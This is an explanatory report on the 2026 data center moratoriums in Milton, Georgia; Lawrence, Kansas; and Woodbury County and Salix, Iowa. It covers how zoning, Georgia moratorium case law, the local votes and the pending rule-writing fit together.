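# Data center moratoriums in Milton, Georgia, Lawrence, Kansas and northwest Iowa in 2026

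## What is a data center moratorium, and what happened in these three places?

A data center moratorium is a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving applications for data centers, the buildings or campuses that house computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. In the United States, mostly cities and counties adopt them, typically while they rewrite land-use rules that cover data centers barely or not at all. In June 2026, three places took up moratoriums within two weeks of one another: Milton, a city in northern Fulton County, Georgia; Lawrence, a university city in Kansas; and Woodbury County in northwest Iowa. Salix, a town of about 300 people in Woodbury County, had annexed farmland that spring for a possible project.

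Milton began with a 30-day moratorium and by late July had extended it into January 2027. Lawrence settled on 24 months, twice the length first proposed there, and Woodbury County, Iowa, settled on 12. The Iowa dispute began over land in the town of Salix, but Salix voted down its own moratorium.

### What a data center is, and why power decides where it goes

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026), written for members of Congress, defines a data center broadly as a facility for the computer systems that manage and transmit data. Very small data centers are common under that definition. The City of Charlotte, North Carolina's *Frequently Asked Questions* page for residents lists an IT closet in an office building as the smallest kind.

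The people who packed council meetings in 2026 had hyperscale data centers in mind, which are very large and usually serve a single big technology company. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Data Centers* (2026) describes these as warehouse-sized, with at least 5,000 servers and floor areas from tens of thousands of square feet to more than a million. No single legal definition exists. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence City Commission approves 2-year data center moratorium* (2026) uses a definition from Cisco, the networking equipment maker, with a floor-area threshold of only 10,000 square feet, about two basketball courts. A local law with that threshold would also cover many buildings that nobody was protesting.

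Artificial intelligence is driving the construction. Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was on course to rise another 75% in 2026, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Data centers' electricity demand grew 17% worldwide in 2025, while total electricity demand grew 3%. In the United States, data centers accounted for around half of that year's increase in electricity consumption, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

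The Kansas Legislative Research Department cites an IEA estimate that a typical AI-focused hyperscale data center uses as much electricity a year as 100,000 households, and that the larger ones under construction will use 20 times as much. At least half of a data center's power goes to the computing equipment, and the rest goes to cooling.

Data centers have generally bought their power from the local utility, according to the Congressional Research Service. Connecting a new facility to the grid can take five to ten years, according to a congressional hearing cited in JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development*. Building beside existing high-voltage lines may shorten the wait. Aaron Bilyeu is an executive at Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which wants to build near Tonganoxie, Kansas. He said in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence could be a landing spot for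 data centers* (2026) that the utility first tells the developer how much electricity it can deliver to a site, and the developer then plans a building that will use all of it.

A place like Lawrence could attract interest without inviting it because it already has power infrastructure and spare water. A coal-fired power plant surrounded by high-voltage lines stands just outside the city limits, and the city's water plants can produce 41 million gallons a day, though the city usually sells only 10 or 11 million. Kansas also exempts data centers from sales tax for 20 years if they invest at least $250 million and create 20 jobs. Bilyeu said many of the state's projects began with that exemption. But 38 states now offer some tax incentive, by the Kansas Legislative Research Department's count, so a tax break probably matters more for getting a state considered than for determining the site.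 Iowa Public Radio's *Potential data center sparks moratorium push in northwest Iowa* reported that at Salix, an affiliate of the utility MidAmerican Energy took options on the farmland before it had a customer for the site, and planned to transfer them to a future electricity customer.

### How a city or county controls land

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* explains that states and localities typically decide where data centers can go, though some projects need federal approvals. Localities do this mainly through a zoning code, a law that divides land into districts, such as residential, commercial and light industrial, and lists what an owner may build in each. Milton's is called the Unified Development Code, and Lawrence's is called the Land Development Code. The City of Lawrence (2025) announced that a new version of its code would take effect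 on April 1, 2025, the biggest revision since 2006.

A zoning district's rules can allow a use, prohibit it, or allow it case by case. If a use is allowed *by right*, the owner of a project that meets the district's written standards gets a permit without a vote by an elected body. Lawrence's new code allowed data centers by right in industrial districts, the Lawrence Journal-World reported in June in *Lawrence City Commission interested in a moratorium on data center development* (2026). Case-by-case approval requires a *special use permit*, which some places call a conditional use permit. The owner applies, the public gets a hearing, and officials decide that one case. Lawrence required such a permit for data centers in some of its commercial and mixed districts.

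Allowing a use by right offers only as much protection as the standards it must meet. Lawrence's code had no standards specific to data centers, so city staff would have reviewed one under the same general requirements as a distribution center, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. The two can differ greatly in power use, water use and noise.

Governments change these rules in two ways. A *text amendment* changes the wording of the code for every property it covers. In Woodbury County, the zoning commission, an advisory body, holds a hearing on the proposed wording. The elected Board of Supervisors then holds its own hearing and may defer, reject or adopt the change, according to the county's *First reading of zoning ordinance text amendments* (2025). A *rezoning* moves a parcel from one district to another without changing the code's wording. SDPB's *Sioux Falls City Council approves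 rezoning of proposed data center land* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the city council of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, rezoned 145.6 acres as light industrial at a six-hour meeting so that a 500-megawatt data center could go ahead.

Residents often have the most leverage when land is being rezoned, and a town can lose that leverage without realizing it. Lawrence once annexed and rezoned land for an industrial park before it knew of any company that would build there. If the zoning allows data centers by right, anyone who later buys a lot in such a park can build one, and the city would struggle to refuse. Some projects need both a rezoning and a special use permit. Social Circle, Georgia, allows data centers by right only on heavy industrial land, but developers were asking the council to rezone property to light industrial and grant special use permits, according to The Covington News'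 *Social Circle extends moratorium*.

County zoning applies only to the *unincorporated area*, the land outside city limits, because cities zone the land inside their own boundaries. Woodbury County (2026) noted this limit in its announcement of public meetings about data centers. Linn County, in eastern Iowa, wrote extensive data center rules that cover more than two-thirds of its territory, but the two big projects already there, Google's and QTS's, are in Cedar Rapids and subject to that city's laws, according to Inside Climate News' *Facing Its Third Data Center, an Iowa County Rolls Out Extensive Zoning*.

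A city can also move the boundary through *annexation*, which brings outside land into its limits and puts that land under the city's zoning instead of the county's. After Linn County passed its ordinance, Google turned to a site that the city of Palo would annex, county officials said in Iowa Public Radio's *Google eyes data center in Palo to bypass Linn County regulations* (2026). The roughly 900 acres at Salix had also been annexed. In August, Iowa Public Radio's *Northwest Iowa town votes against a data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the land would still need a rezoning before anyone could build a data center on it.

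### What a moratorium stops

A moratorium temporarily stops a local government from taking applications under its zoning code, without changing the code itself. Woodbury County's *Twelve (12) month Moratorium on the acceptance, processing, and approval of applications* is fairly typical. For a year, staff may not accept, process or approve any application for a data center on unincorporated land, including applications for rezonings, site plans and building permits. The resolution exempts data centers already in operation, routine repairs to them, and projects that had every final approval before it took effect. A developer with only some approvals is not exempt, but in some circumstances might claim a *vested right*, a legal right to finish under the older rules.

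Milton's freeze also covered business licenses and certificates of occupancy, according to the City of Milton's *Council enacts 30-day moratorium on data center-related applications* (2026), so it could in principle stop a company from opening a data center in an existing building.

A moratorium's scope also depends on how it defines a data center. Woodbury County's definition is meant to be read broadly and includes both hyperscale data centers and enterprise ones, which a business runs for its own computing, but data handling must be the facility's main purpose. Lawrence's planning director, Jeff Crick, made a similar distinction in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence City Commission starts process of developing data center rules* (2026). He said codes normally classify a building by its principal use, so a hospital's server room would not count as a data center. Crick expected the definition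 to be central to the city's new rules.

Unlike a permanent ban, a moratorium expires, and the government that adopts one is supposed to write rules in the meantime. Milton's city attorney described the moratorium as a planning tool that gives staff time to review the code, according to the meeting summary *Council honors Nan Buckner for lasting impact on equestrian community* (City of Milton, 2026). Woodbury County's resolution orders staff to draft definitions and standards, and the county's zoning commission has held public meetings on the question. More than 140 people attended the September 21 meeting in Moville, according to *Substantial opposition to data centers voiced in Woodbury County zoning meeting* (Hayworth, 2026).

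Politicians stress that a moratorium is not a ban. "This is not a ban on data centers, y'all," Minneapolis council member Aurin Chowdhury said of a five-month pause that passed 7 to 5 in June, in MPR News' *Minneapolis Downtown Council welcomes exemption for downtown in data center moratorium* (2026). Some Lawrence residents asked their commissioners for a total ban on hyperscale data centers. In practice, a pause that keeps being extended may look much like a ban to a developer with a closing date on a piece of land, and a town can end its study period by adopting rules so strict that nobody builds.

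A moratorium also differs from refusing one project. The Sioux Falls council was deciding on one 145.6-acre site, and if it had voted no, another developer could have applied the next day to build elsewhere in the city. A moratorium delays every applicant of the kind it covers, including future ones, although Lawrence let owners ask for an exception. It is not a decision about the merits of any particular site or company.

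Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would impose a national moratorium, halting data center construction and expansion until Congress legislates on AI, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. The local moratoriums are much more modest, delaying paperwork within a single jurisdiction for a stated number of days or months.

### The four governments

The three places involve four governments, because Salix and the county around it each make their own zoning decisions.

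| Government | June 2026 | Latest decision | Application pending? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milton, Georgia | June 15: adopted a 30-day moratorium, unanimously | July 20: extended it by up to 180 days, into January 2027 | None reported | City of Milton |
| Lawrence, Kansas | June 9: asked staff for a proposal within 30 days; took no vote | July 14: adopted a 24-month moratorium and began two text amendments | None known to the planning director | Lawrence Journal-World |
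| Woodbury County, Iowa | June 23: adopted a 12-month moratorium for unincorporated land, 5–0 | The June 23 vote; new rules under study in September | None reported on county land | Woodbury County |
| Salix, Iowa | No vote on a moratorium reported | August 20: rejected a one-year moratorium, 3–2 | None reported; Google in early planning, land not yet rezoned | Iowa Public Radio |

Milton's pause will have lasted about seven months from the first vote if the council lets it run to term. Milton and Lawrence can each lift their moratoriums early, and Woodbury County's board can shorten or lengthen its own by resolution. The Salix council had at first backed the concept of a one-year pause on July 8, also by 3 to 2, according to Siouxland Public Media's *More than 100 people in Salix, Iowa debate merits of data center* (2026).

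Milton's attorney spoke of being prepared "should we receive an application," and the city of Lawrence told the Journal-World in the spring that nobody had filed one there. The only named company was Google, in Salix. Its representative told the council on August 20 that the company had not decided how much water or energy the site would use.

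## Why did Milton begin with only 30 days?

Milton probably chose 30 days because that is roughly as long as a Georgia city can safely freeze applications without first advertising and holding a public hearing. The council wanted the pause to start that night. Over the next five weeks, the city advertised a hearing, held it, and extended the pause into January 2027.

### Three votes in five weeks

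The council passed the first moratorium unanimously on June 15, and the City of Milton made clear the next day that later votes could extend it. It stopped the city from accepting any of these for a data center:

- rezonings
- land disturbance permits, which a builder needs before clearing or grading a site
- building permits
- special use or conditional use permits
- business licenses
- certificates of occupancy, which allow people to start using a finished building
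- any other permit for siting, building, expanding or operating a data center

The last item makes the list open-ended. It also covers expansion, so a company could not have avoided the freeze by enlarging an existing data center.

City Attorney Ken Jarrard told the council that data centers were "one of the most talked about land uses" and raised both concerns and opportunities "depending on where you stand." He called a pause "a very common sort of thing" for a government with zoning power and said it would help the city prepare in case an application arrived. WSB-TV (2026) reported that he also connected the vote to recent events around metro Atlanta. In the remarks the city published, he took no position on whether Milton should allow data centers.

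In a second vote on July 6, the council extended the freeze to July 21 because the original 30 days would have run out on July 15, between two regular meetings. The agenda summary in the City of Milton's *City Council, staff set to begin public discussion of FY 2027 budget* (2026) said the extra days would let the city "satisfy legal notice requirements" and consider a longer extension after an advertised hearing.

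At that hearing, on July 20, two residents spoke, and the council then voted unanimously to extend the moratorium by up to 180 days. According to an automated meeting summary from GatherGov, a service that tracks local development news, the arguments for the pause concerned infrastructure costs, environmental damage and property values, while those against it concerned future revenue and the need to move quickly in a competitive market.

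The city's written case for the extension was more specific than Jarrard's remarks in June. The City of Milton's *Council set to vote on another extension of data center moratorium* (2026) listed utility demand, infrastructure capacity, noise, lighting, emergency response, traffic, appearance, environmental effects and compatibility with neighboring land. Staff would use the time to review the existing rules, draft amendments, hear from the people affected and bring recommendations to the council. The 180 days end on January 16, 2027, counting from the July 20 vote.

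### What Georgia law requires

Georgia's Zoning Procedures Law requires a local government to hold a public hearing before it makes a *zoning decision*. The government must also publish a notice in a local newspaper 15 to 45 days before the hearing, giving its time, place and purpose, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Supporters and opponents must each get at least ten minutes to present their case, under a provision set out in the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1405* (2022), a bill to revise the law.

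The bill defines a zoning decision as a "final legislative action" that has a result such as adopting or repealing a zoning ordinance, changing its text, rezoning a parcel, or granting or denying a special use permit. The Supreme Court of Georgia (2018) quoted the notice requirement in a dispute over a conditional use permit for 75 acres near Jasper, so the requirement matters for single properties as well as citywide rules.

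Any data center amendment that Milton adopts will need a hearing, because it will change the text of the zoning code. It is less clear whether a moratorium needs one. Neither the definition of a zoning decision nor the notice requirement mentions moratoriums, and the notice section sets no maximum length for them. If a moratorium counts as a zoning decision, a court could void one adopted without a hearing. A developer who applied in the meantime could then demand a decision under the old rules.

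### A dispute over billboards

The most relevant Georgia opinion concerns a moratorium in Roswell, which borders Milton. After a trial court struck down Roswell's sign ordinance in November 1999, the city council imposed a moratorium on applications for signs larger than 128 square feet or taller than 12 feet. The moratorium was due to expire on January 1, 2000, and the council adopted it without following the Zoning Procedures Law.

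During that month the billboard company Outdoor Systems filed four applications. Roswell did not approve them, and the company sued, claiming a vested right to its permits. The trial judge ruled that the moratorium was void because the city had not given the required notice.

A majority of the Supreme Court of Georgia reversed that ruling in *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc* (2001). The majority held that a ban of about a month was not a "final legislative action," so it was not a zoning decision and needed no hearing. Their reasons were that the moratorium was temporary, covered only large signs, and responded to a court order that had invalidated the existing rules. They also thought a hearing would have achieved little because there were no new rules to comment on yet. Roswell later held a public hearing on the proposed sign regulations, on December 20.

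The majority protected only a "reasonable" temporary moratorium and did not say how long one could last without a hearing. One footnote cites a 1963 Minnesota case in which the court threw out a nine-year hold on a building permit. Another distinguishes a 1987 Georgia case in which the court found that what Monroe County called a moratorium on commercial development was really a system requiring builders to get the commissioners' permission. So a Georgia city that skips the hearing is fairly safe at about one month, but the opinion gives it little guidance on a pause of several months.

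Milton's first vote fits this precedent reasonably well, since the pause was short and covered a single land use. But no court had struck down Milton's code, so the city could not cite an emergency like Roswell's. With the July 6 extension, the freeze had run for 35 days by the time of the hearing, slightly longer than Roswell's. A judge would probably not have cared much about the extra days, because the council was using them to arrange the hearing.

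Two justices disagreed with the majority's reasoning. Justice Benham supported the result but objected that the majority had invented an exemption that is not in the statute. Benham argued that zoning means regulating land by district, so a moratorium that applies uniformly across a city is not zoning and the Zoning Procedures Law does not apply to it. Justice Carley dissented, arguing that even a brief moratorium is final in the sense that it ends an owner's right to pursue a use under the existing rules.

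Under Benham's reading, Milton could have adopted the full 180-day moratorium on June 15 without a hearing, because its data center freeze covers the whole city. Even the 30-day moratorium would have been void under Carley's reading. The majority's view is the law, and it gives cities a good reason to start with about a month.

### Why the city did not simply advertise first

Milton could have announced a hearing in June and adopted one long moratorium at the end of it, but developers would have learned from the newspaper notice that they had at least 15 days to apply under the old rules.

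Milton's council had already seen this concern in a draft resolution on an earlier moratorium, included in the *Agenda Staff Memo* (2025) by Buscemi, then the city's director of special projects. According to the draft, without a pause, owners and developers often rush to apply so they can avoid the new rules. Those rules may then exempt anyone who has already applied, leaving the council able to regulate only later applicants.

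A short emergency pause solves this. The city first stops accepting applications without warning, then advertises the hearing on a longer moratorium, so nobody can use the notice to rush in an application.

The notice period also helps explain the second vote. To hold a hearing on July 6, Milton would have had to publish notice by June 21, only six days after the first vote. For a hearing on July 20, it had until July 5. The city evidently missed the earlier deadline and needed a second vote to cover the gap after July 15. A first pause of 36 days would have avoided that vote, but it would also have exceeded the month that the Supreme Court had approved.

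Cherokee County, which adjoins Milton, took a similar approach in July, adopting a 30-day pause and scheduling an August 18 hearing on extending it, according to WSB-TV's *30-day data center moratorium approved by Cherokee County commission* (2026). Chamblee's council adopted a longer, 180-day moratorium on July 21, Rough Draft Atlanta (2026) reported. Savannah scheduled an August 27 hearing on a temporary moratorium, according to the city's *Public Hearing on Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026).

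Thirty days would be very short for a complete moratorium. *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, recommends at least 180 days so that a community has time to learn about the issue and take part. Milton reached that length only with its third vote.

### Milton had done this before

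Milton's council had used the same sequence five months earlier, in a dispute about houses in AG-1, the city's agricultural zoning district. Tracie Wildes, the deputy community development director, said homes were getting larger and adding amenities while lots stayed about the same size, according to the City of Milton's *Moratorium on new applications affecting certain AG-1 lots extended* (2026). Plans to split land into one to three small lots also went through a quicker review than larger subdivisions did. Staff commonly found problems later, during permitting, and sometimes after the owner had sold the lots.

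The council acted quickly. On the afternoon of January 8, the City of Milton's *City Council convenes a Special Called Meeting on January 9* (2026) gave notice of a meeting at noon the next day with a moratorium as its only item. The pause applied to dividing AG-1 property into three or fewer lots of less than three acres each. The City of Milton's *Council set to discuss AG-1 small lot parameters, vote on moratorium extension* (2026) explained that larger subdivisions and larger lots could go ahead.

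The council approved the moratorium 5 to 1, according to Citizen Portal's *Milton council approves 5–1 emergency moratorium on small-lot subdivisions in AG1 zone* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting. According to the summary, Jarrard told the council that the pause would prevent a wave of applications that could vest under the existing rules. The moratorium would run until February 7, and staff would advertise a hearing for February 2 before proposing any extension. One council member was concerned about property rights and asked how many parcels the moratorium would affect, but staff did not have a count.

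The council extended the pause on February 2 and again on February 9, according to a City of Milton staff memo. The second extension was for 120 days, though members said they hoped to use as little of that time as possible. That spring, the city reported that staff had surveyed the people affected, held two feedback sessions and a zoning information meeting, and drafted amendments for the Planning Commission.

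On April 13 the council adopted new rules and lifted the moratorium, about eight weeks before it would have expired. One rule limits lot coverage to 20% on parcels that touch a public street. Another requires a 20-foot natural strip along roads when an owner divides land through the quicker process. The council put off other proposals for more study, according to the City of Milton's *Council approves amendments, deferrals related to AG-1 proposals* (2026).

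The method was familiar, and in this case the city kept its promise to be brief, finishing in 94 days. It helped that staff already had five years of data on lot sizes and building footprints, and that the council was willing to leave some of the proposals for later.

An earlier moratorium in Deerfield, the area around Highway 9, went much more slowly. According to Buscemi's memo, it began on May 6, 2024 as an emergency pause meant to last four weeks while the city advertised a longer one. After a hearing, the council extended it for six months. In December the council added two more months, and staff then asked for another five, to July 7, 2025. The city was working with consultants on a design manual for the district and had not yet started the text amendments.

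| Moratorium | First pause | Extensions | How it ended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deerfield, most zoning applications | May 6 to June 3, 2024 | To December 2, 2024, then to February 3, 2025 | Staff sought a further extension to July 7, 2025 | Buscemi |
| AG-1, small-lot subdivisions | January 9 to February 7, 2026 | Votes on February 2 and February 9, the second for 120 days | Lifted April 13, 2026, with new rules | City of Milton; Citizen Portal |
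| Data centers, citywide | June 15, 2026, for 30 days | To July 21, then for up to 180 days | Due to expire in January 2027 | City of Milton |

The first pause lasted about a month in all three cases, regardless of how long the work would take. Milton's June vote was therefore a poor guide to how long the city would stay closed to data centers.

### A bill that would end the practice

Some state legislators think cities use moratoriums too freely. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 611* (2026) would limit them to 90 days and bar a city from renewing one or imposing another of the same type for a year afterward. It would also require 45 days' public notice before the first vote, with data to justify the pause. If a moratorium ran past 90 days and reduced a property's value, the owner could sue for losses, including interest and maintenance costs.

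Its sponsors were mainly thinking about housing. The bill's findings attribute nearly 30% of the cost of building a home to government delays and regulations, and do not mention data centers. But the limits would apply to data centers too. Under the bill, Milton would have had to announce by May 1 that it intended to freeze applications on June 15, giving any interested developer more than six weeks to file. The AG-1 moratorium, even though the council ended it early, lasted four days longer than the bill would allow.

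An exception covers declared emergencies, natural disasters and imminent threats to public health or safety. A data center that nobody had yet proposed would be hard to fit into any of those categories. LegiList, a bill-tracking site, listed the measure as still in committee, with its last action on March 3, 2026.

### The code review since July

By early December 2026, Milton had not announced any draft data center rules, a hearing on them, or a decision to lift the moratorium early, though staff may well have been working on the rules. The city had other planning work that autumn, including an update of its comprehensive plan, which sets out its long-term goals for land use. The council was due to vote on the update in October.

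The council has little time left. To adopt a text amendment by January 16, it must publish notice of the hearing by January 1, and the AG-1 rules went through several rounds of public comment before a vote. The council could also extend the moratorium again, as it did in Deerfield, or let it expire. If it expires, a developer could apply the next day under the same code that the city decided in June it needed time to review.

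## How did Lawrence move from a request for study to a two-year pause?

Lawrence's commissioners lengthened a proposed one-year pause to two years because their planning director could not say whether new data center rules would take 12 months to write or 24. Three months earlier, the mayor had thought the existing rules were good enough. No developer applied in the meantime, but residents learned what the zoning code allowed and came to City Hall in large numbers to object.

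### What the mayor thought in April

In April 2026 the Lawrence Journal-World reported that the city's code allowed data centers by right on industrial land and set no standards specific to them. The city regulated battery storage much more carefully, requiring a special use permit in every zoning district. On industrial land, the owner of a large battery system must also keep the surrounding 10 feet clear of anything that could burn and have a plan for eventually removing the system. The drafters had evidently thought about large electrical installations but probably did not think of a data center as one.

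Mayor Brad Finkeldei told the newspaper that the city's regulations gave "sufficient oversight on any such project." Lawrence has little open land, so Finkeldei expected the developer of a large data center to build in the surrounding county or ask the city to annex the site. The city has broad discretion to refuse an annexation. But Finkeldei said more rules might be necessary as the technology changed. Susie Carson, the city's economic development director, said staff would work on new rules only if the commission told them to.

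The mayor's argument holds up fairly well for a thousand-acre campus on farmland. It is weaker for a smaller data center on land already zoned industrial, and the city's economic development leaders were looking for hundreds of acres for a new industrial park. In a fact sheet meant to calm fears about data centers, the Kansas Department of Commerce (2026) warned that protections such as setbacks, screening and height limits "do not happen automatically" and that local governments are responsible for writing them. Lawrence had not written any specifically for data centers.

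### Senate Bill 98

Residents also had some reason to expect that a company might come. Senate Bill 98, in effect since July 1, 2025, exempts data centers from state sales tax for 20 years. It also exempts them from use tax, the equivalent of a sales tax for goods bought out of state. To qualify, a company must invest at least $250 million and create 20 jobs within five years. At the minimum investment, that is one job for every $12.5 million, so the jobs requirement is unlikely to stop a company that can afford the investment.

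The exemption covers construction materials, equipment and maintenance labor. It lasts 20 years, so it should save a company money when it first equips the building and each time it replaces its servers. Sedgwick County (2026), which includes Wichita, described it as an exemption from both state and local tax, so cities and counties also give up revenue.

Aaron Bilyeu, the Cloverleaf executive, told the Lawrence Journal-World that the biggest companies rarely go to states without such an exemption. Bilyeu's company stood to benefit from the law, but opponents of data centers agreed with him about its effect and cited it as a reason for the city to act quickly.

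The law also bars data centers from the discounted electricity rates that other industries often get, according to Jenny Tatman, the economic development director of Coffey County, Kansas. She was explaining the county's own one-year pause to KVOE, a radio station in Emporia. In November 2025 the state's utility regulator approved a separate rate plan for very large electricity customers, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. These measures cover what data centers pay for power, but not how far a data center must be from a house or how much noise it can make at night.

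### Douglas County's "de facto pause"

Douglas County, which surrounds Lawrence, had been working on the same problem since 2024 without adopting a moratorium. Its interest began after a cryptocurrency mine failed in McLouth, about 15 miles north of the county line, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *After a cryptocurrency mine failed in McLouth*. (A cryptocurrency mine is a building or set of trailers full of computers that earn digital money by solving equations, and it uses a lot of electricity.) In July 2024, the county commissioners began a text amendment covering crypto mines, data centers and battery storage. More than 20 months later, staff had no draft or timetable.

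County officials said they did not need a moratorium because they were already in a "de facto pause." According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *No moratorium, but no green light*, if the county's zoning regulations do not list a use, the director of zoning and codes looks for the closest listed use, comparing factors such as equipment, staffing, hours and traffic. If nothing is comparable, the director must start an amendment to define the new use. Staff decided that data centers did not fit any existing category. Karl Bauer, a county planner, said staff would not decide on any data center application until the amendment was finished.

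The de facto pause has much the same result for a developer as a moratorium, which is a binding act of the elected commission. But the pause is only a statement by staff about how they intend to treat applications, and a company could dispute their claim that nothing in the regulations is comparable.

Harvey County, north of Wichita, had a similar experience after a crypto company parked trailers of noisy machines beside an electrical substation. Planners said nothing in the county code allowed the operation, and the company replied that nothing prohibited it. The county won the resulting lawsuit after two years, then adopted a formal moratorium. Its planning director, Karen Rothe, said this seemed the clearest way to tell companies not to apply.

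Lawrence could not have copied Douglas County's approach of relying on regulations that did not mention data centers, because the city's code expressly allowed them. Without a moratorium or a change to the code, city staff would have had to process a data center application.

At a May 6 work session, Douglas County commissioners heard that statutes and case law limit blanket bans, and that the county might instead regulate by size or power use, according to The Lawrence Times' *Douglas County residents ask commission to consider moratorium on battery systems* (2026). Staff planned to draft the battery rules first, then turn to data centers. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Commissioners weigh infrastructure limits as Douglas County begins discussing rules* reported that one commenter worried about the eventual cost of dismantling these facilities.

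### The June request

In May, after a work session on the land development code, city commissioners first asked staff to look into what the city could do about data centers, possibly including a moratorium, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence community members urge city commission to adopt moratorium on data centers*.

Residents wanted something firmer. About 50 people came to the public comment period on June 9, and some had to stand in the lobby. Seven of them spoke about data centers, raising worries about water, noise, brownouts and the loss of farmland. Holly Krebs, lead organizer of the advocacy group Coalition for Collaborative Governance, said another 54 people had written to the commission in the previous few days. She told the commissioners that Senate Bill 98 had increased developers' interest across Kansas and that some neighboring counties had already adopted moratoriums.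 Leavenworth County, to the northeast, had a 90-day pause, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Leavenworth Co. officials reverse course, slow down on data center* (2026).

Krebs and other residents had drafted a three-year moratorium that would have stopped current applications as well as new ones, although the city had no current applications. Another speaker, Dominique Sexton, presented a pause as a neutral step that would neither allow nor prohibit data centers in the long run. Many opponents would go further later in the summer and ask for a permanent ban.

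Vice Mayor Mike Courtney suggested a moratorium "concurrent with the planning department's technical analysis of data centers," without specifying a number of months. It would last as long as planners needed to study the subject and recommend restrictions. The commission asked staff to bring back a proposal within 30 days but did not vote, the Lawrence Journal-World reported.

Courtney's version gave the city a reason for whatever length of pause it eventually chose. The residents' three-year figure may have been a sensible guess, but nobody had yet asked the planners how long the work would take.

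### From 12 months to 24

By July 14 the commissioners had already decided they wanted a moratorium. They had put it on the consent agenda, which is for routine items that a board approves together without debate, but took it off so that the public could discuss it. More than 75 people attended. Finkeldei told them, "You don't have to convince us of that," but residents still spoke for about an hour.

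The draft moratorium would have lasted 12 months, with a possible extension. Jeff Crick, the planning director, said the new rules could take one or two years, and the commission unanimously chose 24 months to make sure staff had enough time. The moratorium will end in July 2028 unless the city repeals it sooner.

The two-year moratorium will run its full term unless the commissioners vote to end it early. The one-year pause in the original draft could have lasted just as long, but only if they had voted to extend it in the summer of 2027. The change spares the city the repeated extensions that Milton's council has needed, but it also removes a date on which staff would have had to show some progress.

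Some residents thought two years might be too short to understand the effects on water and electricity. But Deputy City Attorney Randy Larkin said that a moratorium of five years, or one with no end date, probably would not survive in court.

The commission also began two text amendments that night. One would require a special use permit for any data center. The other would set the actual rules, and Courtney supplied a list of subjects for staff to study:

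- water use and other environmental effects
- energy requirements
- the effect on residents' utility bills
- noise and light
- mandatory setbacks, the minimum distances between a building and its property lines

Courtney thought these amendments mattered more than the moratorium. "The teeth are in the text amendment," he said. He was probably right, since new rules can stay in the code after the moratorium ends.

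The study will take a good deal of staff time, and Crick warned that it could delay or suspend some of the planning department's other long-range and special projects, according to The Lawrence Times. He did not name the projects or estimate the cost. Krebs offered her coalition's help with the research, and Commissioner Mike Dever suggested using language other places had already written. Both ideas could save some work, but staff would still have to decide which limits suited Lawrence.

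The moratorium does not bind the city's two universities, the University of Kansas and Haskell Indian Nations University. According to the Lawrence Journal-World, Commissioner Amber Sellers said the city could not impose a pause on them but could invite them to join it.

### Is the exception a loophole?

Much of the July 14 argument was about a clause that lets a property owner ask the City Commission for an exception. One resident, Katie Hasty, wanted a clean one-year moratorium "without a loophole that lets favored projects skip the line." Michael Almon of the Sustainability Action Network, an environmental group, said that a moratorium the commission could nullify at will was not a moratorium.

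Larkin said that the clause protected the city from liability and gave landowners due process. Finkeldei, who is also an attorney, said that if the moratorium allowed no exceptions, a developer "could sue us tomorrow," but that with the clause, a developer would need an actual project and would have to apply for an exception before having standing, the right to sue. The courts would decide how much protection this gives, but the city would at least be defending its decision on a particular project.

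The commission kept the clause but required a public hearing on any request and added a test of whether the project is "consistent with the intent of the text amendment" that staff were developing. The hearing is a real concession to the critics. The test is rather vague, because in July the text amendment on data center standards was only Courtney's list of subjects to study. A commission could probably find that a project did or didn't fit the intent, depending on whether it wanted to approve the project.

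Almon was right that the commission can undo its own moratorium, but it could do that without the exception clause, because a majority of commissioners can repeal the moratorium at any time. The clause lets the commission exempt one developer while the moratorium still applies to everyone else, which is the favoritism Hasty was worried about.

In July, the code also still allowed data centers by right on industrial land, and the public hearing did not close that gap. Once the commission had granted an exception, a developer with industrial land could have gone on to an ordinary staff review with no further public vote.

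### The special use permit

The special use permit amendment closed that gap. It went first to the Lawrence-Douglas County Planning Commission, an advisory body, which recommended it by 6 to 1 on September 21. As the Lawrence Journal-World's *Planning Commission recommends adding more layers to approval process for data centers* (2026) reported, planner Drew Bealby described it as "just more layers of public engagement." The City Commission adopted it 5 to 0 on October 20. A developer who wants to build during the moratorium now has to go through these steps:

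1. Bring a project to the City Commission and ask for an exception, at a public hearing.
2. If the commission grants it, wait while staff study the project and draft conditions.
3. Attend a second hearing, before the Planning Commission, which votes and can add or remove conditions.
4. Attend a third hearing, before the City Commission, which votes on the permit and can also change the conditions.

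The permit requirement has no expiration date, so a data center in Lawrence would still need a City Commission vote if the moratorium ended. Within about six months, the city had therefore fixed the problem that the Journal-World identified in April, well before the end of its two-year study.

Planning commissioner Gary Rexroad cast the only vote against the amendment, objecting to "putting something in place before the definitions are done." He said that not every data center is hyperscale, and asked whether a biotech company would need a permit for the servers that store its data. Crick replied, as he had in July, that much would depend on a building's main purpose.

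Crick's answer covers a server room inside an office or a laboratory, but not a small company that only rents out server space, because data handling is the main purpose of that company's building too. Such a company might use a tiny fraction of a hyperscale data center's power and still need the same permit.

Most people at the September meeting had the opposite complaint. Iris Craver, a resident who had sent the planning commissioners a letter with more than 300 names, told them, "What we need is an absolute ban." Speakers brought up utility rates and the environment, and some also worried about the risks of the artificial intelligence agents the data centers would run.

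### What Lawrence has not written yet

At its October meeting, the City Commission discussed why it could not ban data centers that night. Courtney asked staff about a ban, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence City Commission approves extra layers of oversight for data centers* (2026). Bealby answered that the city could not really enforce one because it had no concrete definition of a data center. Commissioner Kristine Polian then asked what would happen if the city prohibited "hyperscale" data centers without defining the word. Larkin said this could accidentally make some existing businesses illegal, and he advised against writing the rules piecemeal.

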